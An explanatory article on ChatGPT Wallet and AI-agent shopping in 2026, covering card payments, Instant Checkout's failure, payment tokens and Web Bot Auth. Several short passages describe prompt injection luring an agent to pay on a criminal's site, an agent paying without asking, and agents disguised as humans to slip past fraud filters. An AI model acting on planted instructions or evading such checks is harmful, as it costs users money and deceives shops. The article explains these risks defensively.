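# ChatGPT Wallet and AI agent shopping in the 2026 holiday season

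## How AI agents came to buy things online

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent does some or all of the shopping. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task of several steps for a user, such as finding, comparing and buying a product. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) explains the term by distinguishing agents from chatbots, which only answer questions.

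In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest American technology and retail companies offered such agents to ordinary shoppers or introduced rules for dealing with them. On 13 November OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for goods with a substitute card number after the user approves the purchase. OpenAI built the Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and opened it first to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Google, Walmart, Amazon and Meta made competing moves between September and December.

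This was OpenAI's second attempt to get people to buy through ChatGPT. The first, a "Buy" button inside the chat, lasted less than six months.

### Finding, filling a cart and paying

Online shopping involves three tasks that place very different demands on software. Finding a product means turning a request like "a desk lamp under $80 that clamps to a shelf" into a short list. Software can do this with just product descriptions and reviews, and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the shopper's time.

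Filling a cart is more complicated, because it involves choosing a colour, checking stock, entering an address, picking a delivery date and applying any coupon. That takes live data from the shop and often access to the customer's account there. Paying takes a card or another source of money and the authority to spend it, and a mistake at this stage is expensive or at least tedious to undo.

Before September 2025, ChatGPT's shopping feature worked much like a Google search. It suggested products and linked to the shops' websites, where the user completed the purchase (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*). Moving the purchase itself into the chat proved harder. As late as March 2026, Axios described AI as mainly influencing what people decided to buy, and much less where they paid (*Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*, 2026).

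### How an ordinary card payment works

Paying online depends on a chain of companies that most shoppers never think about. Suppose someone buys a $60 lamp with a Visa card.

1. The shopper types the card number, expiry date and security code into the shop's checkout page and presses the button to pay.
2. The checkout page sends those details and the amount to the shop's payment processor, a company that the shop hires to handle card payments. Stripe is a large one.
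3. The processor sends a request for approval into the card network, usually by way of the shop's own bank. A card network, here Visa, carries payment messages between the shop's side and the cardholder's bank.
4. The network uses the opening digits of the card number to identify the issuer, which is the bank or company that gave the shopper the card, and forwards the request.
5. The issuer checks that the account is open and has $60 available, runs the request through its fraud system, and approves or declines it. Sometimes it asks the shopper for a further check first, such as a code from a text message. The answer goes back along the same chain, normally within seconds.
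6. The shop claims the money, often on the day it ships the lamp. The issuer pays through the network, the companies in between take their fees, and the $60 appears on the shopper's card bill.

American Express often fills two of these places at once, since it runs a network and also issues many of the cards on it.

The merchant of record is the business that legally makes the sale, and it is responsible for delivery, refunds and disputes. Its name normally appears on the card bill. If an order never arrives, the shopper complains to the merchant of record. If the merchant doesn't resolve the complaint, the shopper can dispute the payment with the card issuer, which may reverse it. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the merchant loses the money unless it can show that the charge was valid.

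This arrangement works less well when an agent does the buying. The issuer ordinarily sees the name of the shop and the amount, but little or nothing about what is in the basket, so it is as likely to approve $60 for the wrong lamp as for the right one. Fraud systems also check for signs that a familiar person is using a familiar device, and an agent running in a data centre shows few of them. When OpenAI launched the Wallet, it wrote that shops must take care not to block agents by accident and that risk systems must be able to recognise agents' legitimate purchases.

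### Three routes to the till

An agent can reach the payment step by using the shop's website in a browser, sending the shop a structured order through a shared protocol, or using a gateway the shop has built for agents.

The browser route needs no cooperation from the shop. The model examines the page, clicks or types, and checks the result, repeating this until the items are in the basket and the payment form is on the screen. OpenAI released its first agent of this kind, Operator, in January 2025. It could fill in forms and place orders in a cloud browser, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out that July and worked on its own virtual computer. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before any consequential action and that users could take over the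 browser or stop the task at any point. VentureBeat reported that when a site required a login, users could enter their details through a special browser view.

An agent that uses a browser can, in principle, buy from even a small shop that has never heard of it. But the shop designed its pages for people, hasn't agreed to sell to agents, and may well treat the agent as an unwanted bot. The agent also needs a way to pay. Before the Wallet, the user generally typed in a card number or had one saved with the shop.

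A protocol lets an agent order from a shop without using its web pages. The shop supplies its product list in an agreed format, the agent sends back an order in the same format, and the shop's computers accept or refuse it. OpenAI and Stripe released one such standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in September 2025, and Google's checkout uses another. When announcing ACP, Stripe argued that a shared standard was necessary because no business could realistically maintain a separate connection to every agent. Orders sent this way are exact, and the shop has consented to receive them. However, an agent cannot buy from a shop that has not adopted the protocol, and it cannot use a coupon or a loyalty account if the connection does not support one.

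With a gateway, the retailer sets the terms. On 21 October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which let a customer register each AI assistant separately inside a Walmart account. The Straits Times reported that Walmart likened this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT are a looser version of the same idea, because the shopper starts in the chat and then moves into an environment the retailer controls. The drawback is that an agent that buys from ten retailers may have to deal with ten gateways, each with its own rules.

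A retailer can also refuse outside agents altogether: in September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site.

### The rise of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's first serious attempt at selling inside ChatGPT was Instant Checkout, which relied on a protocol. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 with *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), when more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. At launch, US users, including those on the free plan, could buy from US sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, but only one item at a time. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, would follow soon, including the clothing brands Skims, Spanx and Vuori.

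A purchase began when a user asked ChatGPT an ordinary question. ChatGPT listed products, with a "Buy" button where the seller had enabled the feature. The user pressed it and confirmed the order, shipping address and card. Stripe then issued a payment token, a stand-in for the card that was valid only for that merchant and that total, and ChatGPT passed it to the merchant, which could accept or decline the order. If the merchant accepted, it charged the payment method, calculated the sales tax, shipped the goods and handled any returns.

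The seller remained the merchant of record, so OpenAI was not legally the seller. OpenAI collected a small fee from the merchant on each completed purchase and charged the shopper nothing. It said that the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A merchant that had not enabled it could therefore rank below a rival selling the identical item.

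The software did little more than relay information between buyer and seller, and the user confirmed every step. Kahn could easily imagine a later version in which people let ChatGPT buy things from a single prompt without checking with them again, but OpenAI had not built that.

More partners signed up over the autumn. Walmart agreed to sell through ChatGPT. In late October PayPal announced it would put its digital wallet into ChatGPT from 2026, so people could pay from a linked bank account, a card or a stored balance. PayPal also planned to process payments and handle verification for sellers, which would have spared individual merchants from registering with OpenAI, according to City AM's *PayPal teams up with OpenAI to enable payments in ChatGPT*. In December the grocery delivery company Instacart brought its service into ChatGPT with payment inside the chat. Groceries were a more demanding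 test than a single vase from Etsy, because an order can include dozens of items and the shop may run out of any of them.

### The retreat of March 2026

Almost none of the million Shopify merchants expected to sell through ChatGPT had started doing so by early March 2026. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president told an investor conference on 3 March that only around a dozen merchants on the platform were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT. The research firm Forrester dates the quiet removal of Instant Checkout to the next day in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

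OpenAI explained publicly on 24 March, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that the first version of Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to ...". Merchants would use their own checkouts from then on, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products.

Retailers' complaints were more specific than "flexibility". In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail, a trade publication, that the feature needed live stock figures, coupons and promotions, customer data, a link to the retailer's loyalty programme, and store pick-up before it was ready for general use. It never became ready, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). CNBC also reported that the feature did not always show current information on items, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine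 Early AI Commerce Strategies*.

Another, simpler explanation was that few people bought anything. According to Modern Retail's summary of a report by the technology news site The Information, a person familiar with the project said OpenAI's staff saw users researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales, although it valued the visitors ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its site. Instacart said that only a very small percentage of its orders came from AI agents. By March its app, too, sent shoppers to Instacart's own website to pay.

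The only hard comparison came from Walmart. Daniel Danker, its executive in charge of AI, product and design, told WIRED that the conversion rate, or the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for products sold directly inside ChatGPT than for those that required a click through to Walmart's website. PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped. Here's what comes next* dates the WIRED report to 18 March and counts the figure among the first hard performance numbers from a major retailer testing this kind of selling.

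This comparison deserves some caution. Danker gave a ratio but not the underlying rates. Walmart sold only a selection of its goods inside the chat, so the two groups of products may have differed in ways that affected sales. People who click through to a shop's website may also already be keener to buy.

Danker's own explanation was that customers feared getting five boxes instead of one if they checked out after every item, and disliked paying for one item separately when they already had others in their Walmart cart. Both complaints were about single-item checkout, a limit that OpenAI had announced on the first day and had meant to lift.

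Retailers had their own reasons for wanting the checkout back. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a shop that lets someone else handle the sale loses the chance to show the customer anything else and ends up as a supplier of commodities. Expedia, the travel company, said that its customers preferred to book with a brand they trusted, which may be true, though Expedia has an interest in saying so. The failure of Instant Checkout is decent evidence that shoppers did not want a basic, one-item checkout inside a chat window. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would let an agent handle a whole errand, because Instant Checkout never offered that.

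After March, most large retailers let ChatGPT find the product but took the payment themselves. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and others supplied product data to ChatGPT through ACP. Shopify's merchants took payment in their own online stores, which opened in a browser inside the ChatGPT app. Walmart launched an app within ChatGPT that supported customer accounts, its loyalty scheme and its own payment system. Gap instead let shoppers buy its clothes directly inside Gemini, Google's AI assistant, through Google's protocol.

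### From a Buy button to personal agents

OpenAI continued its work on payments in June 2026, when it agreed with Visa to build Visa's payment tools into its agent system so that agents could eventually complete purchases without the user checking out by hand each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would be able to set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent could pay, and decide when it had to ask for approval, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. Visa was already connected to nearly all shops, whereas Instant Checkout had required each shop to connect to OpenAI individually.

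Instant Checkout was part of a chatbot that responded only when a user asked it something. In autumn 2026, three personal agents appeared within about six weeks. By contrast, these connect to a user's email, calendar and other apps, remember preferences, and keep working while the user is away. Their commercial appeal, according to Shao (2026) in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*, is that such an assistant could become the first place people turn when they need something done.

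- 8 September 2026: Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada. On 21 October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI launched dots, the agents through which it would later offer ChatGPT Wallet. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI began with subscribers to its Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise plans.
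- 21 October 2026: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Duet, aimed at professionals and small-business owners. It checks connected accounts every few hours for jobs such as chasing unpaid invoices, and it can buy things online with the user's approval. Anthropic called it a research preview and admitted paying subscribers from a waitlist, as CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported.

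## How a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet works

ChatGPT Wallet gives one of OpenAI's dots a card number that works in a shop's existing payment form, so in principle the dot can buy from a shop that has never dealt with OpenAI. Instant Checkout instead connected each shop to OpenAI. Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's product lead for monetisation and payments, told CNBC that OpenAI had helped people find things they wanted and, as the next step, hoped to help them complete the purchase (quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

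### From request to charge

Suppose a user wants to send her nephew a chess set and has $60 to spend. She has already added a card to the Wallet, which she needs to do only once. She describes the gift to her dot, which searches, compares a few sets and adds a wooden one to the basket at one shop. The set costs $51, plus $5 for delivery and $4 in sales tax.

The dot then has to stop so that the user can review the items, the total and the card, and approve the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan or Face ID, Apple's facial recognition. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), this approval also creates a record of the purchase the user authorised the agent to make.

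Next, the card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The dot uses the token to complete the shop's checkout. The payment then goes to the issuer as usual. If the issuer approves it, the $60 appears on the user's card bill, and she earns the card's normal rewards.

The shop handles this much like any other online card sale. It sets the price, ships the chess set and handles returns, so a user whose set arrives without a bishop complains to the shop.

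The purchase can still fail at the shop. The tokens work with existing checkouts, but the risk software in front of those checkouts may reject them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*.

### Why the approval comes before the token

Per-purchase approval requires the user to confirm each order before the agent may pay. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent was also supposed to ask first, but that depended on the model behaving as intended. If a user had typed her card number into a shop's form, a model that misunderstood its instructions might have placed the order without asking.

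With the Wallet, the network issues the token only after the user has passed the security check. A dot that fails to ask the user, or that a malicious web page has misled, has no token to pay with. This is probably the design's most useful safety feature, because it doesn't require the model to be reliable.

But it protects only payments made through the Wallet. Many people save a card with the shops they use most. If a dot is signed in to one of those accounts, it might be able to pay with the saved card, and the user would again be relying on the model to ask before paying.

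A security check such as Face ID is better at establishing who approved a purchase than whether that person understood it. The phone's owner could look at the screen and approve a chess set without noticing that it's a travel edition with a paperback-sized board. An approval screen that lists the items, total and card makes it easy to catch a $600 charge or a second chess set. A wrong size, a late delivery date or a no-returns policy is easier to miss, and people who approve several orders a week may stop reading the screen.

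The other drawback is delay. A dot can keep working while its user is asleep or in a meeting, but it cannot pay until she picks up her phone. The delay hardly matters for a chess set in early December, but it matters more if the last one in stock sells while the dot is waiting.

### What a payment token does

The network keeps a private record that links each token to a real card. When the chess shop sends a request containing the token, the network looks up the card and passes the request to the issuer. The shop never has the real number, so a hacker who breaks into its customer database can't steal it from there. If a token leaks, the network can cancel it, and the user can keep her card and every subscription charged to it.

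Phone wallets such as Apple Pay have used the same idea for more than a decade, but they normally need the shop to offer a special payment button, and the phone supplies a one-time code with each payment. OpenAI's tokens come with the number, security code and expiry date that an ordinary card form asks for, so OpenAI can describe the Wallet as a way to pay that businesses can accept with their existing systems.

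It could also make a stolen token useful, because a thief who obtained all three details could type them into a payment form, just as the dot does. How much the thief could spend depends on whether the network restricts the token to one shop, one amount or one use.

If the token works only at the chess shop, the thief can't use it to buy a television elsewhere. A $60 limit would cap the loss at the price of the gift. If the token expires after one charge, he has to use it before the dot does. Without any of these limits, he could keep spending, much as he could with a stolen card number, until the token expired, someone cancelled it or the issuer's fraud system detected the fraud.

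OpenAI's published description of the Wallet, as reported by Newsroom America and Pogorelec, includes none of these limits. This is odd because OpenAI said explicitly in 2025 that Instant Checkout's tokens were valid only for specific amounts and merchants. The Wallet may well have similar restrictions, but Instant Checkout's rules don't establish that.

The June agreement between Visa and OpenAI comes closest to an answer. Visa (2026) described its tokens as "bound to specific agents and use cases". Binding a token to an agent would help if the network could detect that a thief's request did not come from that agent. But an ordinary card form has no field for the agent's identity, and Visa did not explain how the check would work when a dot fills in such a form. A "use case" could mean buying a single chess set or all of a user's shopping.

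If the network issues a token after every approval, it probably issues a new one for each purchase, and it could tie that token to the shop and the total that the user has just approved. But a token that allowed only one charge for the exact total would block some legitimate orders. A shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge the card twice, and the final price of groceries can change when the shop weighs them.

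The Wallet seems likely to use single-purchase tokens with some margin, but this is mostly inference, and neither OpenAI nor the networks have publicly confirmed it.

The answer matters because thieves can target AI agents through prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Such text might lead a dot to enter an approved token on a criminal's site instead of the chess shop's. The token would fail there if it were restricted to the chess shop, but the user could still lose $60 if it were restricted only by amount.

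### Who gets which information

The table follows the purchase of the $60 chess set step by step. It is based on the launch descriptions and on how card payments normally work. Some entries depend on details that OpenAI has not explained.

| Party | Information it has | Information it lacks, or may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (the dot) | The user's request, the shop's pages, the basket, the delivery address and the total | The real card number |
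| OpenAI | The request, the order, the choice of card and the record of approval | Possibly the real card number, depending on how the Wallet stores cards |
| The shop | The items, the nephew's address, and the token with its security code and expiry date | The real card number and the user's conversation with the dot |
| The card network | The token, the real card number, the shop's name and the $60 total | Usually the list of items |
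| The issuer | The cardholder's account, the shop's name and the $60 total | Usually the list of items and the conversation |

OpenAI promises that the Wallet won't share the real card details with the business or the agent, but this promise doesn't cover whether OpenAI itself holds them. The user has to enter the card when she sets up the Wallet, and it is unclear from the launch descriptions whether OpenAI keeps the number afterwards or passes it to the card network and keeps only a reference to it.

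OpenAI also knows the most about the purchase. The shop learns what she bought, and the issuer learns where she spent $60. OpenAI can know that she first asked about telescopes, rejected two chess sets as too expensive and then approved this one.

### Who could use it, and what it cost

At launch, the Wallet was available to US Pro subscribers aged 18 or older who had an eligible card issued in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) lists the eligible cards as Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Business Premium and Enterprise subscribers could already use dots, but the launch terms did not include them.

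Those terms cover only "eligible" cards, and the launch reports by Steele and Newsroom America do not establish whether OpenAI accepts debit cards, prepaid cards or the virtual card numbers that some banks let customers create. A US-issued card with a Visa logo may therefore not qualify.

American Express gave more precise terms when it announced wider access to the Wallet on 2 December, in a news release that Targeted News Service republished two days later. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro, could now use the Wallet with an American Express card if they lived in the US, were at least 18 and had access to dots. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that the supported cards were US consumer and small-business cards issued by American Express itself. This would exclude cards that run on the American Express network but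 come from another bank.

The announcement covered only American Express cards, so it doesn't show whether Plus subscribers could also add a Visa or Mastercard at that point. It came two days after Cyber Monday, and only Pro subscribers could use the Wallet during the Black Friday weekend.

OpenAI said at launch that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, and Inquisitr reports that nearly 100 million were paying for it by the end of September. Only some of the Pro subscribers could pay through the Wallet, and OpenAI has not published how many. It presented the limited start as a way to learn from early use. Its description of the Wallet also mentions agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex, two of its other products, which suggests that it intends to extend the Wallet beyond dots.

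Newsroom America's detailed summary of the launch mentions no fee for shops or users beyond the subscription. Instant Checkout's merchant fee was easy to arrange because merchants had signed up with OpenAI, but a shop that receives a Wallet order through its ordinary checkout may have no contract with OpenAI. The shop still pays its usual card-processing costs.

OpenAI could make money from the Wallet in other ways, such as payments from networks or issuers, but it has not disclosed any. When Visa described the partnership in June, it mentioned cardholder benefits and "premium consumer and small business credit product experiences" as future possibilities.

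A shopper could not buy the chess set with a ChatGPT balance, which is a separate product from ChatGPT Wallet. The balance holds money from gift cards and account credits, which users can put towards OpenAI's own subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance*.

### The networks' programmes and the "first wallet" claim

OpenAI called ChatGPT Wallet the first wallet that both lets agents pay without access to the user's actual card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The claim depends on both conditions, because the Wallet's three partners were already building ways for agents to pay with tokens before it appeared.

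American Express has the best-documented programme. In April 2026 it released a developer kit called Agentic Commerce Experiences, or ACE. The Paypers' *American Express launches ACE Developer Kit and Agent Purchase Protection* lists five services in it, and the chess set shows what they are for:

- Agent registration lets American Express verify the dot and authorise it to operate on its network.
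- Account enablement lets the cardholder register her card for purchases by agents.
- Intent intelligence captures what she meant to buy, for use when American Express authorises the payment or handles a dispute.
- Payment credentials give the verified agent a token to pay with.
- Cart context supplies information about the basket.

Intent and cart data could help an issuer catch an order for the wrong item. If American Express knows that the cardholder asked for a wooden chess set and that the cart contains a plastic one, it could in principle spot the mismatch before approving the charge.

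Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, called the Wallet the company's first ACE integration, but it may not use all five services. Apetrei reports only that American Express runs validation and risk checks to help ensure that transactions are properly authorised. The company also promised to cover eligible cardholders for certain errors by registered agents.

Visa's programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, combines tokens with agent identification, fraud monitoring and limits that the user sets. In June, on the same day as the OpenAI deal, Visa (2026) also announced a registry of agents and a system for scoring them. These are meant to help issuers, which have to decide within seconds whether an agent is trustworthy and whether the cardholder authorised the purchase.

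Mastercard has done more than release developer kits. Its paper *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* reports live transactions by AI agents in Thailand, with the card company Krungthai Card, and in Latin America, with the bank Santander. It also describes Agent Suite, a platform that helps banks and merchants adopt AI agents.

Before November 2026, people could already pay through an agent without giving it their real card number. ACE had offered tokens to verified agents seven months earlier. Instant Checkout had also combined tokens with the user's confirmation, although OpenAI did not describe that confirmation as a fingerprint or face check.

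The claim to be "first" may be accurate if it refers narrowly to combining a wallet that shoppers can open and use themselves with a security check on every purchase, which OpenAI required. None of the earlier products described here clearly disproves that claim. The networks' programmes are mostly components that other companies build into their products, and Visa's system can require the user's approval for a purchase but can also let an agent spend within a limit. The claim would be wrong if it meant that OpenAI invented private card payments for agents.

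### Approving purchases in advance

OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents make purchases without a check each time, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Users would approve parameters for these purchases in advance, such as spending limits, categories or time periods, with enhanced safeguards that include biometric checks. The launch reports give no date for this change.

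Much of the technology for limiting an agent's spending already exists. The June agreement with Visa provided for such limits, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* advertises "spend and intent controls" for cardholders. Walmart announced spending caps for agents in its own shop a few weeks before the Wallet launched.

Delegation makes most sense for purchases that are small, frequent and dull. Under the Visa deal, agents built with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could eventually buy computing services for developers on their own, within limits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A developer whose agent needs a few cents' worth of computing every ten minutes will not want to approve each purchase with a fingerprint.

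Limits on gift purchases are harder to enforce. The user could tell her dot to spend up to $60 on toys before 20 December and approve that instruction once. When the charge arrives, the network can check the amount, the date and the type of shop, because card networks assign merchants to categories. But a department store sells saucepans and perfume as well as toys, and a payment message that contains only the shop and the total doesn't show which of them the dot bought. A rule about toys would need information about the basket, which American Express's cart service is supposed to supply. Even then, the dot could stay within every limit and buy a poor gift, such as a $58 chess set with a board the size of a paperback.

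## How shops tell a customer's agent from an unwanted bot

A shop can use a valid payment token to confirm that an order is linked to a real card. But the shop first has to let the agent load its pages, and then it has to decide that the order isn't fraudulent. Pogorelec concludes that merchants will have to make most of the adjustments.

### Two ways to lose a good order

When a dot tries to open the chess shop's website, a firewall usually checks the request first. Many shops rent their firewall from a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare that sits between websites and their visitors. If the firewall classifies the dot as an unwanted bot, it may block the page or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. The user then never sees an approval screen, and the card network never issues a token.

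If the dot gets through and the user approves the purchase, the shop's fraud system still scores the order. The system may refuse the order at once, or the shop may cancel it an hour later. A false decline is when a shop's or bank's fraud system refuses a legitimate purchase. A false decline is worse for the user than a blocked page, because she has already approved the chess set and may have stopped looking for a present.

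Steele noted that some retailers and service providers were banning agents from their platforms when the Wallet arrived, and Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself. Shops that would like the sale have a harder technical problem, because they can't tell which visitors to let in.

Shops have good reasons for their defences. Lee, in *The age of agents*, gives mass price scrapers and bots that test stolen credit cards as examples of plainly malicious traffic. In card testing, a criminal uses software to try a list of stolen card numbers at a checkout and find out which still work. According to PYMNTS's *Spreedly Sees Good Bots Becoming an Agentic Commerce Channel* (2026), online retailers have long assumed that bots are bad. Shops lost little by assuming this when almost no bots came to buy anything.

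### Why an agent in the cloud looks suspicious

Fraud systems can rarely identify who is placing an order, so they use small clues to estimate how likely it is to be the cardholder. Gradient's *why web authentication breaks for ai agents* explains that many of these clues work only if the shopper is a person. Gradient has invested in companies that build browser agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but its account is a fair description of how these systems work.

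| Signal | What the system expects from a shopper | What an agent on a cloud computer may show |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A phone or laptop that one person uses regularly | An unfamiliar browser that looks much like those of other agents |
| Location | An internet address near the shopper's home | A data centre in another state or country |
| Browsing pace | Pauses to read, and some going back and forth | Several pages in a few seconds |
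| Typing and mouse | Uneven keystrokes and a wandering pointer | Text that appears all at once, and clicks without any pointer movement |

Because a dot works from the cloud, it can distort several of these signals at once. Suppose its user signs in to her account at the chess shop from her phone in Ohio, and four minutes later the dot signs in from a data centre in Oregon. Security engineers call this "impossible travel", and many systems treat it as a sign of a stolen password. A gift adds to the suspicion because it ships to an address other than the cardholder's, as a thief's order often does.

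The best evidence that the order is genuine is the user's fingerprint or Face ID check, but she did that on her own phone, where the shop's fraud system couldn't detect it.

It makes more sense for an agent to identify itself in a way that an impostor can't copy than to pretend to be human. A developer could add pauses and wobble the pointer, which might get the agent past some filters, but fraudsters use the same tricks, and a shop that discovered the disguise would have good reason to block the agent.

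### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets an automated visitor sign its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

The older ways of identifying a bot all have weaknesses. A browser normally identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent, but any program can send any name. A site can keep a list of an agent's internet addresses, but cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. An agent's operator could give each shop a secret password, but this is impractical for an agent that might visit any shop on the web.

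With Web Bot Auth, a visit to the chess shop goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which can only check them, at a web address it controls.
2. The agent asks the shop for a page and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. They contain the signature, the details needed to check it (including when it expires), and the address of the public key.
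3. The shop, or the CDN in front of it, fetches the public key from that address. It can keep a copy for later visits.
4. The shop checks that the key matches the signature and that the signature has not expired.
5. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent browse and buy, let it browse only, or turn it away.

The shop can also ask an unsigned visitor to come back with a signature. None of this requires the shop and the agent's operator to have dealt with each other before.

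The signature must cover the website's name, so a signature for the chess shop won't work at a bookshop. It doesn't have to cover much else, so someone who copied a minimal signature could attach it to a different request to the chess shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can further limit reuse by having the signature also cover the exact page it is requesting.

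A basic signature doesn't protect the body of a request, which normally contains the items and delivery address when a browser submits an order. To protect these details, the agent can add a digest, a short code calculated from the body, and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, but it seems well worth doing for a checkout.

Shops can also get the check wrong. Suppose a criminal publishes his own key at his own address, and the chess shop saves a copy. He then signs a request with that key but gives OpenAI's address. If the shop's software looks up the key without checking which address it came from, the shop will accept the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI couldn't notice, because the shop never contacted its server. The draft therefore requires sites to match each key with the address that published it.

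### What a signature proves

A valid Web Bot Auth signature proves that somebody holding a key published at a particular web address signed the message. In the words of Meunier and Major's draft, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". People often describe Web Bot Auth more loosely, as proof of who operates a bot. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, writes that it lets a website establish which service sent a request, which is close enough for everyday use.

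A shop has to work out for itself who is behind the key that verifies an agent's signature. If the key is published on OpenAI's domain, the shop can reasonably infer that the visitor is OpenAI's agent, provided it knows that the domain is OpenAI's and that nobody has stolen the private key. But a criminal can register a plausible domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures. If the shop blocks that domain, he can register another. The method helps shops recognise honest agents from one visit to the next, but they still need other ways to catch dishonest ones.

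A signature also doesn't show that the user approved a particular order. An agent that a malicious page has misled still produces valid signatures. The signature doesn't identify the user either, because the protocol does not authenticate human users.

Shops have to get information about approval from another source, which might be American Express's intent service. Merchants can use the service's signals to validate a transaction, according to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants. A shop with both kinds of information could check that it recognised the agent and that the cardholder had asked for a chess set.

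### Who decides which agents to trust

Several large providers already check signatures for their customers. The personal blog post *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel, and reports that OpenAI signed requests from Operator, its earlier browser agent. According to the post, the IETF's working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. The September text was still a draft, so shops and agents were relying on a standard that could change.

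A small shop may therefore never write its own policy and simply use whatever its CDN recommends. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, objects that Cloudflare centralises and curates its list of accepted agents. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare may remove an agent that stops sending traffic. The site concedes that this is quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but considers it gatekeeping as well.

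Both descriptions seem right. The protocol is open to anyone, but a start-up with 200 users might sign every request correctly and still have its agent blocked because it has too little traffic. OpenAI should have little difficulty meeting a traffic threshold.

A list of approved agents is also not always enough, since an agent from a reputable company can have a dishonest user. In August 2026, Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* described an effort to judge traffic by "continuous trust", because a visitor can be good or bad whether it is a bot or a human. This means watching how a visitor behaves after it has identified itself. For example, a shop should stop trusting a signed agent that tries 40 different cards in ten minutes.

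### What OpenAI asks shops to do

OpenAI published its Commerce Partner Playbook, a guide for businesses, alongside the Wallet. The Playbook does not ask shops to build a special connection, according to Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a detailed Korean account of the launch. It asks them to check two things:

- The CDN and firewall should not block requests that carry a Web Bot Auth signature.
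- The risk system should read the information about the user that arrives in the Forwarded header.

It also asks shops to work with their payment and fraud providers on recognising agents' purchases, as Pogorelec reports.

The Forwarded header is a standard way for an intermediary to pass on details of the original visitor, most often their internet address. The chess shop may otherwise see only a cloud computer in Oregon, but with the header it could also learn that the request began with someone in Ohio, where the card's billing address is. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the underlying problem that agents act for millions of people, but their requests reach servers only through intermediaries that hide the user.

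Any program can write anything in this header, so a fraudster could claim to be in Ohio too. The shop should believe the information only when it comes from an agent it has verified. Web Bot Auth lets an agent include extra headers in its signature, and including this one would stop anyone from copying the signature and substituting a different location.

OpenAI's claim that businesses can accept the Wallet with their existing systems is true of the payment form, but somewhat overstated for the other systems involved in a sale. At a large retailer, one team may run the firewall, another the fraud rules and a third the checkout, and a customer's agent needs all three to cooperate. A small shop on a hosted platform may have no access to these settings and will have to wait for its provider to change them.

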